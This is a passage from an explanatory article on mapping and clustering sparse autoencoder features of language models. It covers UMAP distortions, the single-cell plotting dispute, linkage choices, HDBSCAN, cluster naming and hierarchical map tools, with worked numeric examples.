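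A low number of neighbours can also make the map show structure that isn't in the data. McInnes and colleagues laid out points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, using various settings. When the number of neighbours was small, accidents of the sampling appeared as structure. They compare the effect to seeing constellations among the stars and leave open how to detect it. They add that the risk shrinks as the number of points grows, so a map of 16,384 features is safer than one of 500, although a topic within the larger map may still have only a dozen features.

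The other setting, min_dist, controls how tightly the dots are packed. Low values produce dense clumps, and high values spread the dots out so that viewers can tell them apart. McInnes and colleagues call this setting essentially aesthetic. Two maps of the same features can therefore differ greatly in how crowded their regions look just because their makers preferred different values.

### Reading the map

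A feature's near neighbours are the most reliable part of the map. The loss penalizes distance between linked features, so the dots around a feature tend to come from its own list or from its neighbours' lists. However, because the plane has limited room, some of a feature's true neighbours will end up elsewhere. As feature B illustrates, the neighbours shown on the map may also be dissimilar to the feature, even if they are the closest ones available. Judging how close two features actually are requires looking up their cosine.

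Distances between regions are much less informative. If no nearest-neighbour links join the cookery region to the law region, all pairs across the two have weight 0, and UMAP treats them the same whether the average cosine between the regions is 0.2 or −0.2. Their distance on the plane then depends on the starting layout, random pushes and links through other regions. The starting layout uses the whole graph, so the arrangement is not entirely random, but a reader can't tell which parts of it are reliable.

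No algorithm can avoid distorting some of the distances between features on a plane, either. Thousands of nearly perpendicular features are all nearly the same distance apart in the original space, but at most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another. A flat map has to place some of these features side by side and others at opposite edges, which wrongly suggests that some pairs are much more closely related than others.

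Area and density mislead in a similar way. The levelling of weights gives each feature a similar claim on space, so the area of a region depends mostly on how many features it contains and on min_dist. A region of features with nearly identical decoder vectors can cover as much of the page as an equally large group with widely differing ones. Density on the page is no guide to density in the original space for the same reason. (Whether the number of features on a topic says anything about the training data is a separate question.)

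The width of the gaps between regions depends partly on the balance between attractive and repulsive forces. When Kobak and Linderman compared UMAP with t-SNE, the most striking difference was that UMAP made denser clusters with more white space between them. They could get very similar pictures from t-SNE by multiplying its attractive forces by a constant. A wide gap does suggest that few links cross it, but a gap can also appear where the data have none, as happened with the torn circle.

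A region's position on the page means nothing by itself. The loss depends only on the distances between dots, so rotating or reflecting the map doesn't change it. The axes don't measure anything. The isolated formatting features on the map of Llama 3.3 70B may well lack links to other features, but their distance from the rest of the map is arbitrary.

People often read UMAP plots in ways the algorithm does not support. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and interviewed both users of these methods and specialists. They found that analysts frequently use the plots to study how clusters relate to one another, although the distances between clusters are often wrong. They attribute this misuse mainly to limited knowledge of the methods. In one illustration, the original data were already two-dimensional, so leaving the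 points in place would have preserved every distance. UMAP and t-SNE separated the clusters well but got the distances wrong. Two other methods, densMAP and UMATO, gave better distances and densities on the same data.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

Much of the debate about UMAP comes from biology, where researchers use it to map cells. Each point represents a cell, whose vector lists the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) concluded that such maps do more harm than good for exploring data.

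The first test compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plane with its 30 nearest in the original space, across several datasets. The average Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard coefficient, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 of their 30 neighbours, so on average more than half of the neighbours on the plane were not among the true 30. Researchers in this field usually reduce the data to about 50 dimensions with PCA before applying UMAP, but skipping that step did not improve the match and often made it worse.

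To test larger-scale structure, Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from each other type, in the original space and on the plane. The correlation between the rankings was 0.4 or less. They also found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells that were all equally far from one another in one dataset of mouse embryo cells. Groups with a small shared distance had the same patterns of scatter on the plane as groups with a large one. Within such groups, and within groups of nearest neighbours, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew between 4-fold and 200-fold on the plane. They cite a mathematical result that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells within 20% of their true values would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

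Density was unreliable too. Contour plots compared cells grown inside and outside the womb, with UMAP set to use 5 neighbours and then 50. Some populations appeared to exist in only one condition at one setting but overlapped across conditions at the other.

In "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics", Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving the distances between cells as well as it could. The elephant kept the distances between cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did, and kept the spread within each type better. They argued that the shapes in the usual plots are arbitrary, since a layout with a shape chosen in advance scores no worse.

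Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both scores measure distances, which UMAP isn't designed to preserve, and neither captures whether cells of the same type end up together. Lause et al. added two tests. The first measured the share of a cell's 10 nearest neighbours on the plane that were also among its 10 nearest in the original space. The second measured how often a cell's neighbours on the plane correctly predicted its type. On all three datasets, UMAP and t-SNE scored above 15% on the first test and above 90% on the second, while the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA plot scored below 5% on the first and below 62% on the second.

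The two groups' results are compatible. Even in the reply, no method kept as many as 40% of the exact neighbours. UMAP preserves the general vicinity, so most of a cell's neighbours on the plane are not its closest cells in the original data, but they are usually of the same type. Herring and Lister (2025), in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, dispute that nearest neighbours are a sound test. The objection has some force for features, since a feature's fifteenth and sixteenth neighbours may have cosines of 0.301 and 0.300, and swapping them would count as an error without changing anything that matters.

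One weakness of the reply is that its cell types came from clustering, which could favour algorithms that produce clusters. Lause and colleagues addressed this with simulated cells whose true types they knew, and UMAP and t-SNE again separated the types while the elephant and PCA did not. They also measured how compact and separate the cell types were, and UMAP and t-SNE scored much higher than the original data. They take this as a sign that distances in high dimensions are a poor guide and that preserving them may be undesirable. But it also means that the picture makes the types look more distinct than they are by the original distances, which would mislead somebody who wants to know how separate the groups really are.

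Theoretical work supports this worry, at least for t-SNE. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) analyses how the algorithm exaggerates clusters and also discusses how it can understate them. In 2021, Yang and colleagues found that t-SNE missed clear clusters in some real datasets, even after reasonable tuning. A region with no visible subgroups may therefore still contain some.

By the end, the two sides disagreed mainly about how to use the plots. Lause and colleagues accept that the plots distort distances and advise against using positions for further calculations, but they endorse the plots for forming hypotheses, which researchers must then check in the original data. Chari and Pachter think that a plot with so many settings mostly helps people confirm what they already expect, and they prefer smaller plots made for specific questions. The criticism has not changed common practice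 much. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data*, published in July 2026, still describes PCA followed by a neighbour graph, clustering and UMAP as the standard procedure.

Both groups studied cells, and their figures may not carry over to features. Decoder vectors may well be harder to flatten, because a sparse autoencoder spreads them over many directions that are nearly at right angles. Feature maps have no equivalent of cell types, apart from topics that someone assigns from the labels, but the neighbour test doesn't need types. Anyone with the decoder vectors and the positions of the dots can compute it for 16,384 features on an ordinary computer. Publishing the result with the map would let readers know how far to trust a neighbourhood.

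### Other ways to lay out features

PCA is the simplest alternative to UMAP. Its axes have a clear meaning, the directions of greatest variance, and it has no random steps. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple linear projections such as PCA far more often than UMAP or t-SNE. But PCA is poorly suited to features, because their variance is spread over many components. *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape* notes that in such cases PCA preserves global distances but is of little use for plotting. If decoder vectors were spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, two axes would capture less than 0.1% of the variance. Real decoder vectors are spread less evenly, but a two-dimensional PCA plot of them would probably still be a single blob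 in which most topics overlap.

t-SNE is much closer to UMAP. It also gives each point its own scale, so it also discards differences in density, and its perplexity setting plays roughly the role of n_neighbors. Unlike UMAP, it converts similarities on the plane into shares of a total over all pairs, so each dot's position affects every other pair. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a conference poster that compares the two algorithms stage by stage, traces the main difference to how UMAP places the points and not to how it models their relationships beforehand. Speed used to favour UMAP. McInnes and colleagues laid out 3 million word vectors in about 200 minutes, compared with several days for t-SNE, which would matter for a dictionary with millions of features. Kobak and Linderman point out that newer versions of t-SNE are at least as fast in two dimensions.

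PaCMAP, a more recent method, is designed to preserve the broad arrangement of features by using pairs at middle distances as well as near neighbours and far pairs. It weights the middle-distance pairs heavily at first and gradually drops them, so that the near neighbours determine the details. This should make the arrangement of regions depend less on the starting layout. The map still has only two dimensions, so PaCMAP can't show thousands of features at equal distances any better than UMAP can.

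### Mapping only chosen concepts

Another response is to put fewer features on the map. HUMAP, a hierarchical variant of UMAP, does this by showing landmark points first. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan and colleagues instead start from a list of concepts the user wants to find. They doubt that showing every feature at once is meaningful, since many features are low quality or respond to several unrelated things.

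Their tool takes a set of concepts sorted into categories. One set comes from an existing collection of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. A language model helped produce the other, which has 1,683 concepts from eight academic disciplines. For each concept, the tool searches the labels of the roughly 65,000 Gemma Scope features in a layer of Gemma 2 2B. By default, it keeps features whose label embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the concept's embedding. It then lays out only these features with UMAP.

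A second view, made with a method called ball mapper, shows the same features as a network. The program chooses some features as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each in the original space, so that together the balls contain every feature. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. The program groups the features without flattening the space first, so the network can reveal errors in the UMAP view. In one example, three features for music albums share a node. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP misrepresents how close they are. Another node contains features for sugar, honey and bees, which connects food with animals. A map coloured by category could easily hide this connection.

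The network also has arbitrary settings. By default, the tool shrinks the balls until no node has more than five features, a limit meant to reduce clutter. Smaller balls overlap less, so the limit can also remove links.

Yan and colleagues also compared layers. For the everyday concepts, the UMAP view showed one dense mass in early layers, which split into two major clusters in the middle layers and came together again later. They suggest that the model moves from broad representations to specialized ones and then combines them. The pictures are weak evidence for this, because each layer has a separate layout and the search returns a different set of features for each. The network view also showed several smaller clusters in the middle layers instead of two, so the number two may not mean much.

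The main drawback of this approach is that users find only what they thought to look for. A feature that matches no concept on the list never appears, however important it is to the model, yet finding unexpected features is one of the main reasons to map a dictionary. The share of the map that a topic takes up also no longer reflects the dictionary's contents, because it depends on how many concepts on the list concern that topic.

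The approach also brings back the dependence on labels. The positions come from the features' own vectors, but the labels determine which features are placed. A search for "fox" kept returning features for Fox News, with a wolf feature as the nearest neighbour. The tool's similarity cutoff of 0.5 may let in many other irrelevant features, since He and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.475 between default labels of distant features, although the two figures may come from different embedding models. A feature with a vague or wrong label can also be left out, and Yan and colleagues name this reliance on automatic labels as the key limitation of their work.

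## How features are grouped into clusters

A layout gives every feature a position but doesn't assign it to a group. Viewers can draw borders around the clumps by eye, which works better for some features than for others. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) studied the image model InceptionV1 with a group crosscoder, a method related to the sparse autoencoder, trained on rotated and mirrored versions of each image. On a UMAP plot, its features formed distinct families, such as one for divots and corners. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the same layer showed no such clear borders between families, although there was some order within them.

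A clustering algorithm uses a fixed rule to set boundaries between groups of features, even where one group blends gradually into the next. A different rule may produce different clusters.

### Merging from the bottom up

Hierarchical clustering, the method behind the colours of the PAIR map, can be top-down or bottom-up. A top-down algorithm starts with all the features in one group and keeps splitting, while a bottom-up, or agglomerative, algorithm starts with every feature alone and keeps merging. *Performance Benchmarking and Optimisation of Clustering Algorithms* (2026), a study of medical images, chose merging because it avoids the problem of how to split a group. With 16,384 features, there are about 134 million possible pairs to merge, but the number of ways to split the features into two groups has more than 4,900 digits.

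The agglomerative procedure is short:

1. Put every feature in a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters and merge them.
3. Measure the distance from the new cluster to each of the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one cluster is left.

For 16,384 features this takes 16,383 merges. The dendrogram records them as a tree, with single features at the bottom and each merge drawn at a height equal to the distance between the two clusters it joined. To get clusters, the mapmaker cuts the tree at some height, which keeps the merges below the cut and undoes those above it. A lower cut gives more, smaller clusters. The mapmaker can also choose the number of clusters directly. For 30 clusters, the program undoes the last 29 merges.

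Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, describe these algorithms as greedy. Each step makes the best merge available, and no later step can reverse it. They also note that the number of useful groups in a dendrogram can depend on the application. The algorithms produce a tree for any set of vectors, even random ones, so getting a tree doesn't show that the features form a hierarchy of concepts.

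### Four ways to measure the distance between clusters

The distance between two single features comes from the chosen measure of closeness. Once clusters have several members, the algorithm also needs a rule for the distance between groups, known as the linkage. SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, offers seven. Four of them matter most here. For clusters P and Q:

Single linkage = the smallest distance between a feature in P and a feature in Q

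Complete linkage = the largest such distance

Average linkage = the mean of all such distances

Ward linkage = |P||Q| / (|P| + |Q|) × ‖m_P − m_Q‖²

In Ward's formula, |P| is the number of features in P and m_P is the mean of their vectors. The formula gives how much the merge would increase the total squared distance of features from their cluster centres. Ward linkage makes the merge with the smallest increase, which favours compact clusters.

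For example, four features might have the distances AB 0.2, BC 0.3, CD 0.4, AC 0.6, BD 0.7 and AD 0.9. They form a chain in which each feature is fairly close to the next, but A and D are far apart. All four linkages begin by merging A and B. Under single linkage, the distance from C to the pair AB is 0.3, the distance from B to C, so C joins A and B. Under complete linkage the distance is 0.6, and under average linkage it is 0.45. Both are larger than the 0.4 between C and D, so C joins D instead.

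| Linkage | First merge | Second merge | Last merge | Clusters after a cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | A with B, 0.2 | C joins AB, 0.3 | D joins ABC, 0.4 | ABCD |
| Complete | A with B, 0.2 | C with D, 0.4 | AB with CD, 0.9 | AB and CD |
| Average | A with B, 0.2 | C with D, 0.4 | AB with CD, 0.625 | AB and CD |
| Ward | A with B, 0.2 | C with D, 0.4 | AB with CD, 0.95 | AB and CD |

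The Ward row assumes that each distance is one minus the cosine similarity and that the vectors have length one. The squared straight-line distance between two such vectors is twice the listed distance. The assumption matters because the six listed distances can't be straight-line distances, since going from A to C through B is 0.5, which is shorter than the direct distance of 0.6. SciPy warns that its Ward results are incorrect for distances that aren't Euclidean (straight-line), but users have to check this themselves. Someone clustering a table of co-firing scores could easily miss this. SciPy also records Ward heights on a different scale, so a cut at 0.5 here does not correspond to a cut at 0.5 in SciPy.

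Average linkage can be sensitive to small changes in distance. If the distance between C and D were 0.46 instead of 0.40, C would join A and B at 0.45, and the cut at 0.5 would give the clusters ABC and D. Feature C would then change colour on the map.

Single linkage has the opposite fault. It puts A and D in the same cluster because B and C connect them, even though A and D have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. In a dictionary of thousands of features, such chains can join different subjects until most of the map is a single cluster. Researchers still use this rule on decoder vectors, sometimes under another name. For a dictionary trained on the open model Mistral-7B, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) links any two decoder vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treats each connected group as a cluster, which is single linkage with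 a cut at 0.5. The study then counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 80% of the variance in each cluster with more than three members. The median was one dimension for every 1.67 features, so the features in a typical cluster were far from being copies of one direction. A single concept that took up several dimensions would produce this result, but chaining could too.

The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, recommends Ward linkage for noisy data and says single linkage handles noise poorly. This advice is based on two-dimensional toy data, and the documentation warns that it may not apply in very high dimensions, such as those of decoder vectors. Another of its examples, *Various Agglomerative Clustering on a 2D embedding of digits*, groups images of handwritten digits into ten clusters. Single linkage put most of the digits into one very large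 cluster, and most of its other clusters were stray points at the edges. Average linkage also produced a couple of tiny clusters. Ward and complete linkage produced more evenly sized clusters.

Clusters of similar size make a map easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate. If a dictionary has one very large family of features and many small ones, a method that favours balance may split the large family and merge some of the small ones. The linkage behind the PAIR map is unknown, so viewers can't tell whether a preference for balance affected the sizes of its colour groups.

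### The cost of comparing all pairs

Storing the distances for all 134 million pairs takes up just over a gigabyte at eight bytes each, which an ordinary computer can handle. The simplest version of the algorithm searches all the distances again before every merge, so its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. Murtagh and Contreras describe a faster method, which starts at any cluster, moves to its nearest neighbour, then to that neighbour's nearest neighbour, and so on until it reaches two clusters that are each other's nearest. It merges them immediately. For all the linkages in the table above, this method produces the same tree as the slower one, but its running time grows only with the square of the number of features.

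The table of distances still grows with the square of the number of features. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, with about 34 million features, has nearly 600 trillion pairs, and its table would fill more than four million gigabytes. According to a proposal on a Python mailing list, *Add low-memory special case for Euclidean single-linkage clustering*, single linkage with straight-line distances doesn't need the table. But it would still have to compute the distances, and it is the linkage most prone to chaining.

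With millions of features, mapmakers have to approximate the clustering. They can use a fast neighbour search, as UMAP does, and ignore every pair the search doesn't return. *Unspeech* (2018), which clusters speech recordings, uses the algorithm HDBSCAN partly because it can work with such a search. Mapmakers can also cluster a sample of features and assign the rest to the nearest cluster. Either shortcut could miss a link that would have joined two groups, and readers couldn't tell from the finished map.

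### Clusters as dense regions

HDBSCAN, which Bricken and colleagues used for their map, groups features that are densely packed together and can leave features in sparse areas out of any cluster. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026), which uses HDBSCAN to sort publications by topic, describes the method in three steps.

The first is to measure how crowded the surroundings of each feature are. The core distance cᵢ is the distance from feature i to its m-th nearest neighbour, where the user chooses m. A small core distance means a crowded neighbourhood. The second step replaces the distance between every two features with their mutual reachability distance:

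r(i, j) = the largest of cᵢ, cⱼ and d(i, j)

Two features now count as close only if they are near each other and each has enough other features nearby. This moves isolated features farther from all the others, so a sparse string of them is less likely to chain separate clusters together.

The third step builds a tree from the new distances. *Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method* (2025), a study of student physics essays, explains that this tree amounts to single linkage on mutual reachability distances. HDBSCAN ignores any split that breaks off fewer features than a minimum cluster size, then prefers the branches whose members stay together over the widest range of densities. Because it doesn't cut the tree at one height, it can keep both a tight cluster and a looser one, even if no single cut would produce both. It labels all features outside the chosen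 branches as noise.

The four features from before illustrate the second step. With m = 2, the core distances of A, B, C and D are 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The distance between A and B rises from 0.2 to 0.6 because A has only one close neighbour, and the distance between C and D rises from 0.4 to 0.7. B and C, in the middle of the chain, are now the closest pair at 0.4. Cutting this tree at 0.5 would put B and C in a cluster and leave A and D as noise. The same six distances have now produced one cluster of four, two clusters of two, and one cluster of two with two features left over.

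HDBSCAN doesn't require users to choose the number of clusters, but that number still depends on m and the minimum cluster size. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines claims that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, tested this dependence by running the algorithm 11,760 times. It combined 98 minimum sizes with ten values of m for each of 12 topics. The median number of clusters per topic stayed at 8 or more for minimum sizes up to 15 and never fell below 3.5. Those clusters were groups of answers, but a similar sweep for a feature map would take little compute and would show which groups remain when the settings change.

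### What HDBSCAN finds among decoder vectors

One research team tried HDBSCAN on the decoder vectors of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They clustered the vectors in their original space using cosine similarity, then drew the results with UMAP. HDBSCAN classed more than 90% of the Gemma features as noise in every layer. It placed more of the GPT-2 features in clusters, but still only about 35% in the best layer.

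HDBSCAN probably labels so many features as noise because most decoder vectors are nearly at right angles to almost all the others. Their core distances are then all close to 1, and no area stands out as dense. The team had hoped that the noise class would collect useless features, such as dead ones, but it was too large to single them out. "Noise" in HDBSCAN means only that a feature has too few close neighbours, and a perfectly clear feature could be isolated because it represents something that no other feature resembles.

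The features that did cluster were often clearly related. In GPT-2's first layer, 17 features for compass directions formed one cluster, with separate features for "northern", "southern" and "Western". A later layer had a cluster of eight features for days of the week, one of which responded to "yesterday". The same layer had five features for different uses of the word "side", and another cluster covered "points" in scores, percentages and the sense of direction.

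The compass cluster is some evidence that features with opposite meanings can have similar decoder vectors. In this layer, "northern" and "southern" share a cluster, but their vectors may not be close to each other, because the algorithm could have linked them through other features in the 17-member cluster. The clusters for "side" and "points" suggest that features for different meanings of the same word can also have similar decoder vectors. A map of label embeddings might well scatter those features, since a label about the side of a building has little in common with one about taking sides in an argument.

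The team picked these examples because they were interesting and did not measure how many other clusters were equally clear. They also tried ordinary agglomerative clustering and k-means, which divides features among a fixed number of centres, and described the results as mixed.

The weekday cluster follows up *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which clustered GPT-2 decoder vectors to find concepts that need more than one dimension. If a model represents the days of the week in a plane, a sparse autoencoder may cover that plane with several features, which clustering then groups together. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for such groups more directly with k-subspace clustering, which groups decoder vectors that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, even if they point in different directions. This method could group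 two antonyms whose vectors are exactly opposite, because they lie on the same line, while cosine similarity would place them as far apart as possible. But the user has to choose the number of groups (the study tried 512 and 768), and every feature has to go into one of them.

### Clustering before or after the layout

A clustering algorithm can group features by their original vectors or by their positions on the plane. Using the positions is easier and makes a tidier picture. The algorithm then works from the same two coordinates that the viewer sees, so each visible clump gets one colour. This match between colours and clumps is therefore not evidence that either reflects real groups among the original vectors. If UMAP splits a continuous family of features into three pieces, the algorithm will find three clusters, and the language model will name each one.

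Isolated features are a particular problem when clustering the plane. In the original space, HDBSCAN would probably class feature B from the UMAP example as noise, since its nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.9. But UMAP pulls the two together, so B is in a crowded spot on the plane and gets assigned to a cluster. This could make the noise class much smaller even though the relationships between features in the model haven't changed.

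Clustering the original vectors avoids these errors, but most pairs of decoder vectors are nearly at right angles, so the average distance between almost any two large unrelated groups will be close to 1. Under average linkage, differences in the second or third decimal place may then decide which groups merge. These late merges matter most for a map with a few dozen colours, which is made by cutting the cluster tree near the top.

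Bricken and colleagues clustered a ten-dimensional reduction of the features, a compromise between clustering the full vectors and clustering a two-dimensional map. Ten dimensions leave far more room than two, so fewer unrelated features end up next to each other. But UMAP still evens out density, which HDBSCAN measures to find clusters. *Are Economists Open to AI?* also reduces its vectors before clustering them, so this order is not unique to feature maps.

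The colours on the PAIR map hint at whether its makers clustered the points on the plane or the original vectors. Clustering on the plane tends to produce solid patches of colour, whereas clustering the original vectors usually leaves some dots of one colour scattered among others. Clustering both ways and comparing the results would be most informative. The adjusted Rand index compares two clusterings by checking, for every pair of features, whether both put the pair together or both keep it apart. It equals 1 for identical clusterings and is around 0 for chance-level agreement. If either clustering has a noise class, the score needs careful interpretation, since *Unspeech* found it sensitive to the number of outliers.

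### How a cluster gets its name

At this stage a cluster is only a list of features. To name it, the mapmaker usually gives a language model the features' labels and asks for a short phrase that covers them. A cluster with thousands of features may not fit into one request, so the mapmaker has to sample from it. Sampling features near the centre will probably produce a clean name, but one that fits the outlying features less well. A random sample represents the cluster better but may lead to a vaguer name. Since the request asks for a phrase, the model will normally write one even when the features have little in common.

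Clusters can also be named from texts. The team that clustered GPT-2's features labelled whole clusters from the passages that most strongly activated their members. The label for the compass cluster described references to regions or areas, perhaps with geographic or cultural contexts. That is true, but much less precise than "compass directions", which is obvious from a list of the words on which the 17 features fire. On the other hand, the team found a cluster of 11 features in a later layer whose individual labels seemed unrelated, and saw their common meaning only by looking at them as a group. The team believes labelling clusters could work at least as well as labelling single features, but did not test this systematically.

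Names written by people have similar problems. On Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map of SmolLM2, the hand-named category "Markers" includes features for Python return values, a Java annotation, and the opening curly bracket in JavaScript and CSS. Another, "Programming, glyphs, and emojis", includes a feature for colour words in figure captions. Someone who searched for programming features by category name would find the colour-word feature but miss the three code features under "Markers".

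A mapmaker can easily check for such errors by giving a second language model the cluster names and one feature's label, and asking it to assign the feature to a cluster. Names that are too broad, or nearly the same as a neighbouring cluster's name, would lead to wrong assignments.

### Levels of detail

Cutting the dendrogram once gives only one level of detail. With 20 clusters, cookery may be lumped into a group called "everyday life", and with 2,000 the names no longer fit on the screen. An interactive map can instead let users open a region to see more of its features. *HUMAP* (Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues, 2021) is a version of UMAP built for this purpose. It creates its levels without a dendrogram, by selecting a small number of points, called landmarks, to represent the rest, and then repeating the selection to get a still smaller set for the level above.

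HUMAP chooses landmarks by random walks. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and weights the links as UMAP does. From every point it starts ten walks of ten steps each. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current point's neighbours, with a probability proportional to the weight of the link:

probability of moving from i to j = pᵢⱼ / Σₖ pᵢₖ

The points where the most walks end become the landmarks, and the user decides how many to keep. Walks end most often at well-connected points. Marcílio-Jr and colleagues also tried choosing landmarks by density, but that worked only for evenly distributed data. With uneven data, it could leave whole parts of the data without a landmark.

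HUMAP uses more random walks, starting from the other points, to measure how similar the landmarks are. When a walk reaches a landmark, HUMAP adds the walk's starting point to that landmark's neighbourhood. The similarity of two landmarks is the number of points their neighbourhoods share, divided by the size of the largest neighbourhood. Two landmarks can therefore count as similar without being close, if walks from enough of the same points reach both. HUMAP turns the similarities into distances and lays out the landmarks with UMAP's method.

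Every remaining point belongs to one landmark. When a user selects some landmarks, HUMAP lays out their points and keeps the landmarks close to their previous positions, so that the user doesn't lose track of them. By default, the landmarks move only 1% as far as they otherwise would.

Holding the landmarks steady made the full layout match the original distances, measured along the network of neighbours, less well than when the landmarks could move freely. Marcílio-Jr and colleagues tested HUMAP on four datasets of 20,000 to 70,000 points, two of them sets of small images. At the top level, it preserved distances better than ordinary UMAP and an older hierarchical method on some datasets, but not on all. On a set of embryonic cells, the older method kept far more of the true neighbours than HUMAP did. They left experiments with users for later work.

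Concept Explorer applies HUMAP to the label embeddings of 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2. To get the labels, its developers ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from the 16 contexts that activated it most strongly. Each level of the map therefore groups features by how similar their descriptions are, although Marcílio-Jr and Eler write that HUMAP is meant to visualize the structure of the activations.

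Each landmark appears as a circle, with larger circles representing more features. In one example, a landmark represents 20 features related to markers and symbols. Opening it separates them into programming tokens, placeholder markers, and list separators. In another, the user opens a region of punctuation features. One is for dashes and list markers, but most have labels that are variations on "full stop at the end of a sentence". At this depth, the features' positions may reflect little more than differences in how GPT-5 mini phrased the same observation.

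A small circle means only that few other features have similar labels, so the small circles and isolated points that Marcílio-Jr and Eler suggest using to find rare concepts don't necessarily represent features that rarely fire. A feature could fire in every second sentence and still have an unusual label, while a feature for an obscure chemical might have hundreds of neighbours with labels about chemistry. To find features that are rare in text, a user would need to know how often each one fires, and Concept Explorer doesn't use that data.

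The only evidence that Concept Explorer is useful is this one use case, in which its developers explored a single dictionary. They claim that it reveals concepts that are hard to find with existing methods, but they did not run a controlled user study. Such a study could ask two groups of people the same questions about the same dictionary, with one group using Concept Explorer and the other a plain search box, and compare how many relevant features each group found and how long it took.

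## Whether the tree of clusters is a hierarchy of concepts

On a map with several levels of detail, a region for sourdough may lie inside one for baking, which lies inside one for cooking. To judge whether this nesting reflects how the language model organizes its concepts, readers have to distinguish three kinds of tree.

A dendrogram records the order in which an algorithm merged the features of one dictionary. Feature splitting relates dictionaries of different widths. When researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations, several narrow features often replace one broad feature. A concept hierarchy, if the language model has one, places specific concepts such as "corgi" under general ones such as "dog", so that anything that counts as a corgi also counts as a dog.

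### The argument from the dendrogram

The step from a dendrogram to a concept hierarchy takes several premises:

1. Features in the same branch have similar vectors.
2. Features with similar vectors have related meanings.
3. Each branch therefore covers one subject, and the smaller branches inside it cover parts of that subject.
4. The language model represents the wider subject as a concept in its own right.
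5. The model treats the narrower concepts as cases of the wider one.

Under most linkages, features in the same branch have similar decoder vectors by construction, although single linkage can put dissimilar features in one branch by chaining. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar decoder vectors tend to have related meanings, but the relation may be one that no classification would use. For example, the GPT-2 features for "side" have little in common except the word. The claim that every branch covers one subject is weaker, because the algorithm keeps merging clusters until only one is left, so it will join unrelated groups near the top of the tree.

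The last two premises are about the language model, and a dendrogram provides no evidence for them. Clustering uses only distances, and the distance between "dog" and "corgi" is the same in both directions, so distances can't show which feature is the parent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines one feature as the parent of another if it fires whenever the other does.

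### Checking whether a tree fits the distances

Since agglomerative clustering produces a tree even for random vectors, a mapmaker needs some way to measure how well the tree fits. A common check is the cophenetic correlation. The cophenetic distance between two features is the height at which the algorithm first puts them in the same cluster. The check correlates these heights with the original distances over all pairs of features:

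c = Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)(tᵢⱼ − t̄) / √[Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)² · Σ (tᵢⱼ − t̄)²]

Here dᵢⱼ is the original distance between features i and j, tᵢⱼ is their cophenetic distance, and d̄ and t̄ are the averages of these distances. The result is 1 if the cophenetic distances increase linearly with the original distances. The four features A, B, C and D from the linkage example give the following values.

| | AB | BC | CD | AC | BD | AD | Correlation |
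|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| Single linkage | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Average linkage | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| Complete linkage | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

None of the three trees fits well, because the features form a chain. B and C are the second-closest pair, but average and complete linkage put them as far apart as A and D. Single linkage scores highest even though it joins all four features at a low height, so choosing the linkage with the best score could produce the least useful clusters.

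The score can also be high when almost the whole tree is arbitrary. Suppose 200 features form two groups of 100. Distances vary randomly around 0.3 within a group and around 0.9 between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. A tree that separated the two groups and joined everything inside each group at one height would score about 0.99. Only the top split would reflect real structure, and any sub-branches an algorithm found inside the groups would come from random variation in the distances.

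For decoder vectors, by contrast, the correlation can be low even if the dictionary contains hundreds of clear families of features. A map of 16,384 features has 134 million pairwise distances, and most are close to 1, so the correlation depends largely on tiny differences among these. The compass cluster in GPT-2, which is one such clear family, has 17 features and contributes only 136 pairs.

A cophenetic correlation is hard to interpret without a baseline. The mapmaker could cluster random vectors of the same number and dimension and see whether the real features score higher. Even a clear difference would show only that the tree summarizes the chosen distances well. With label embeddings, for example, a high score might reflect stock phrases in the labels.

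### No parents in the tree

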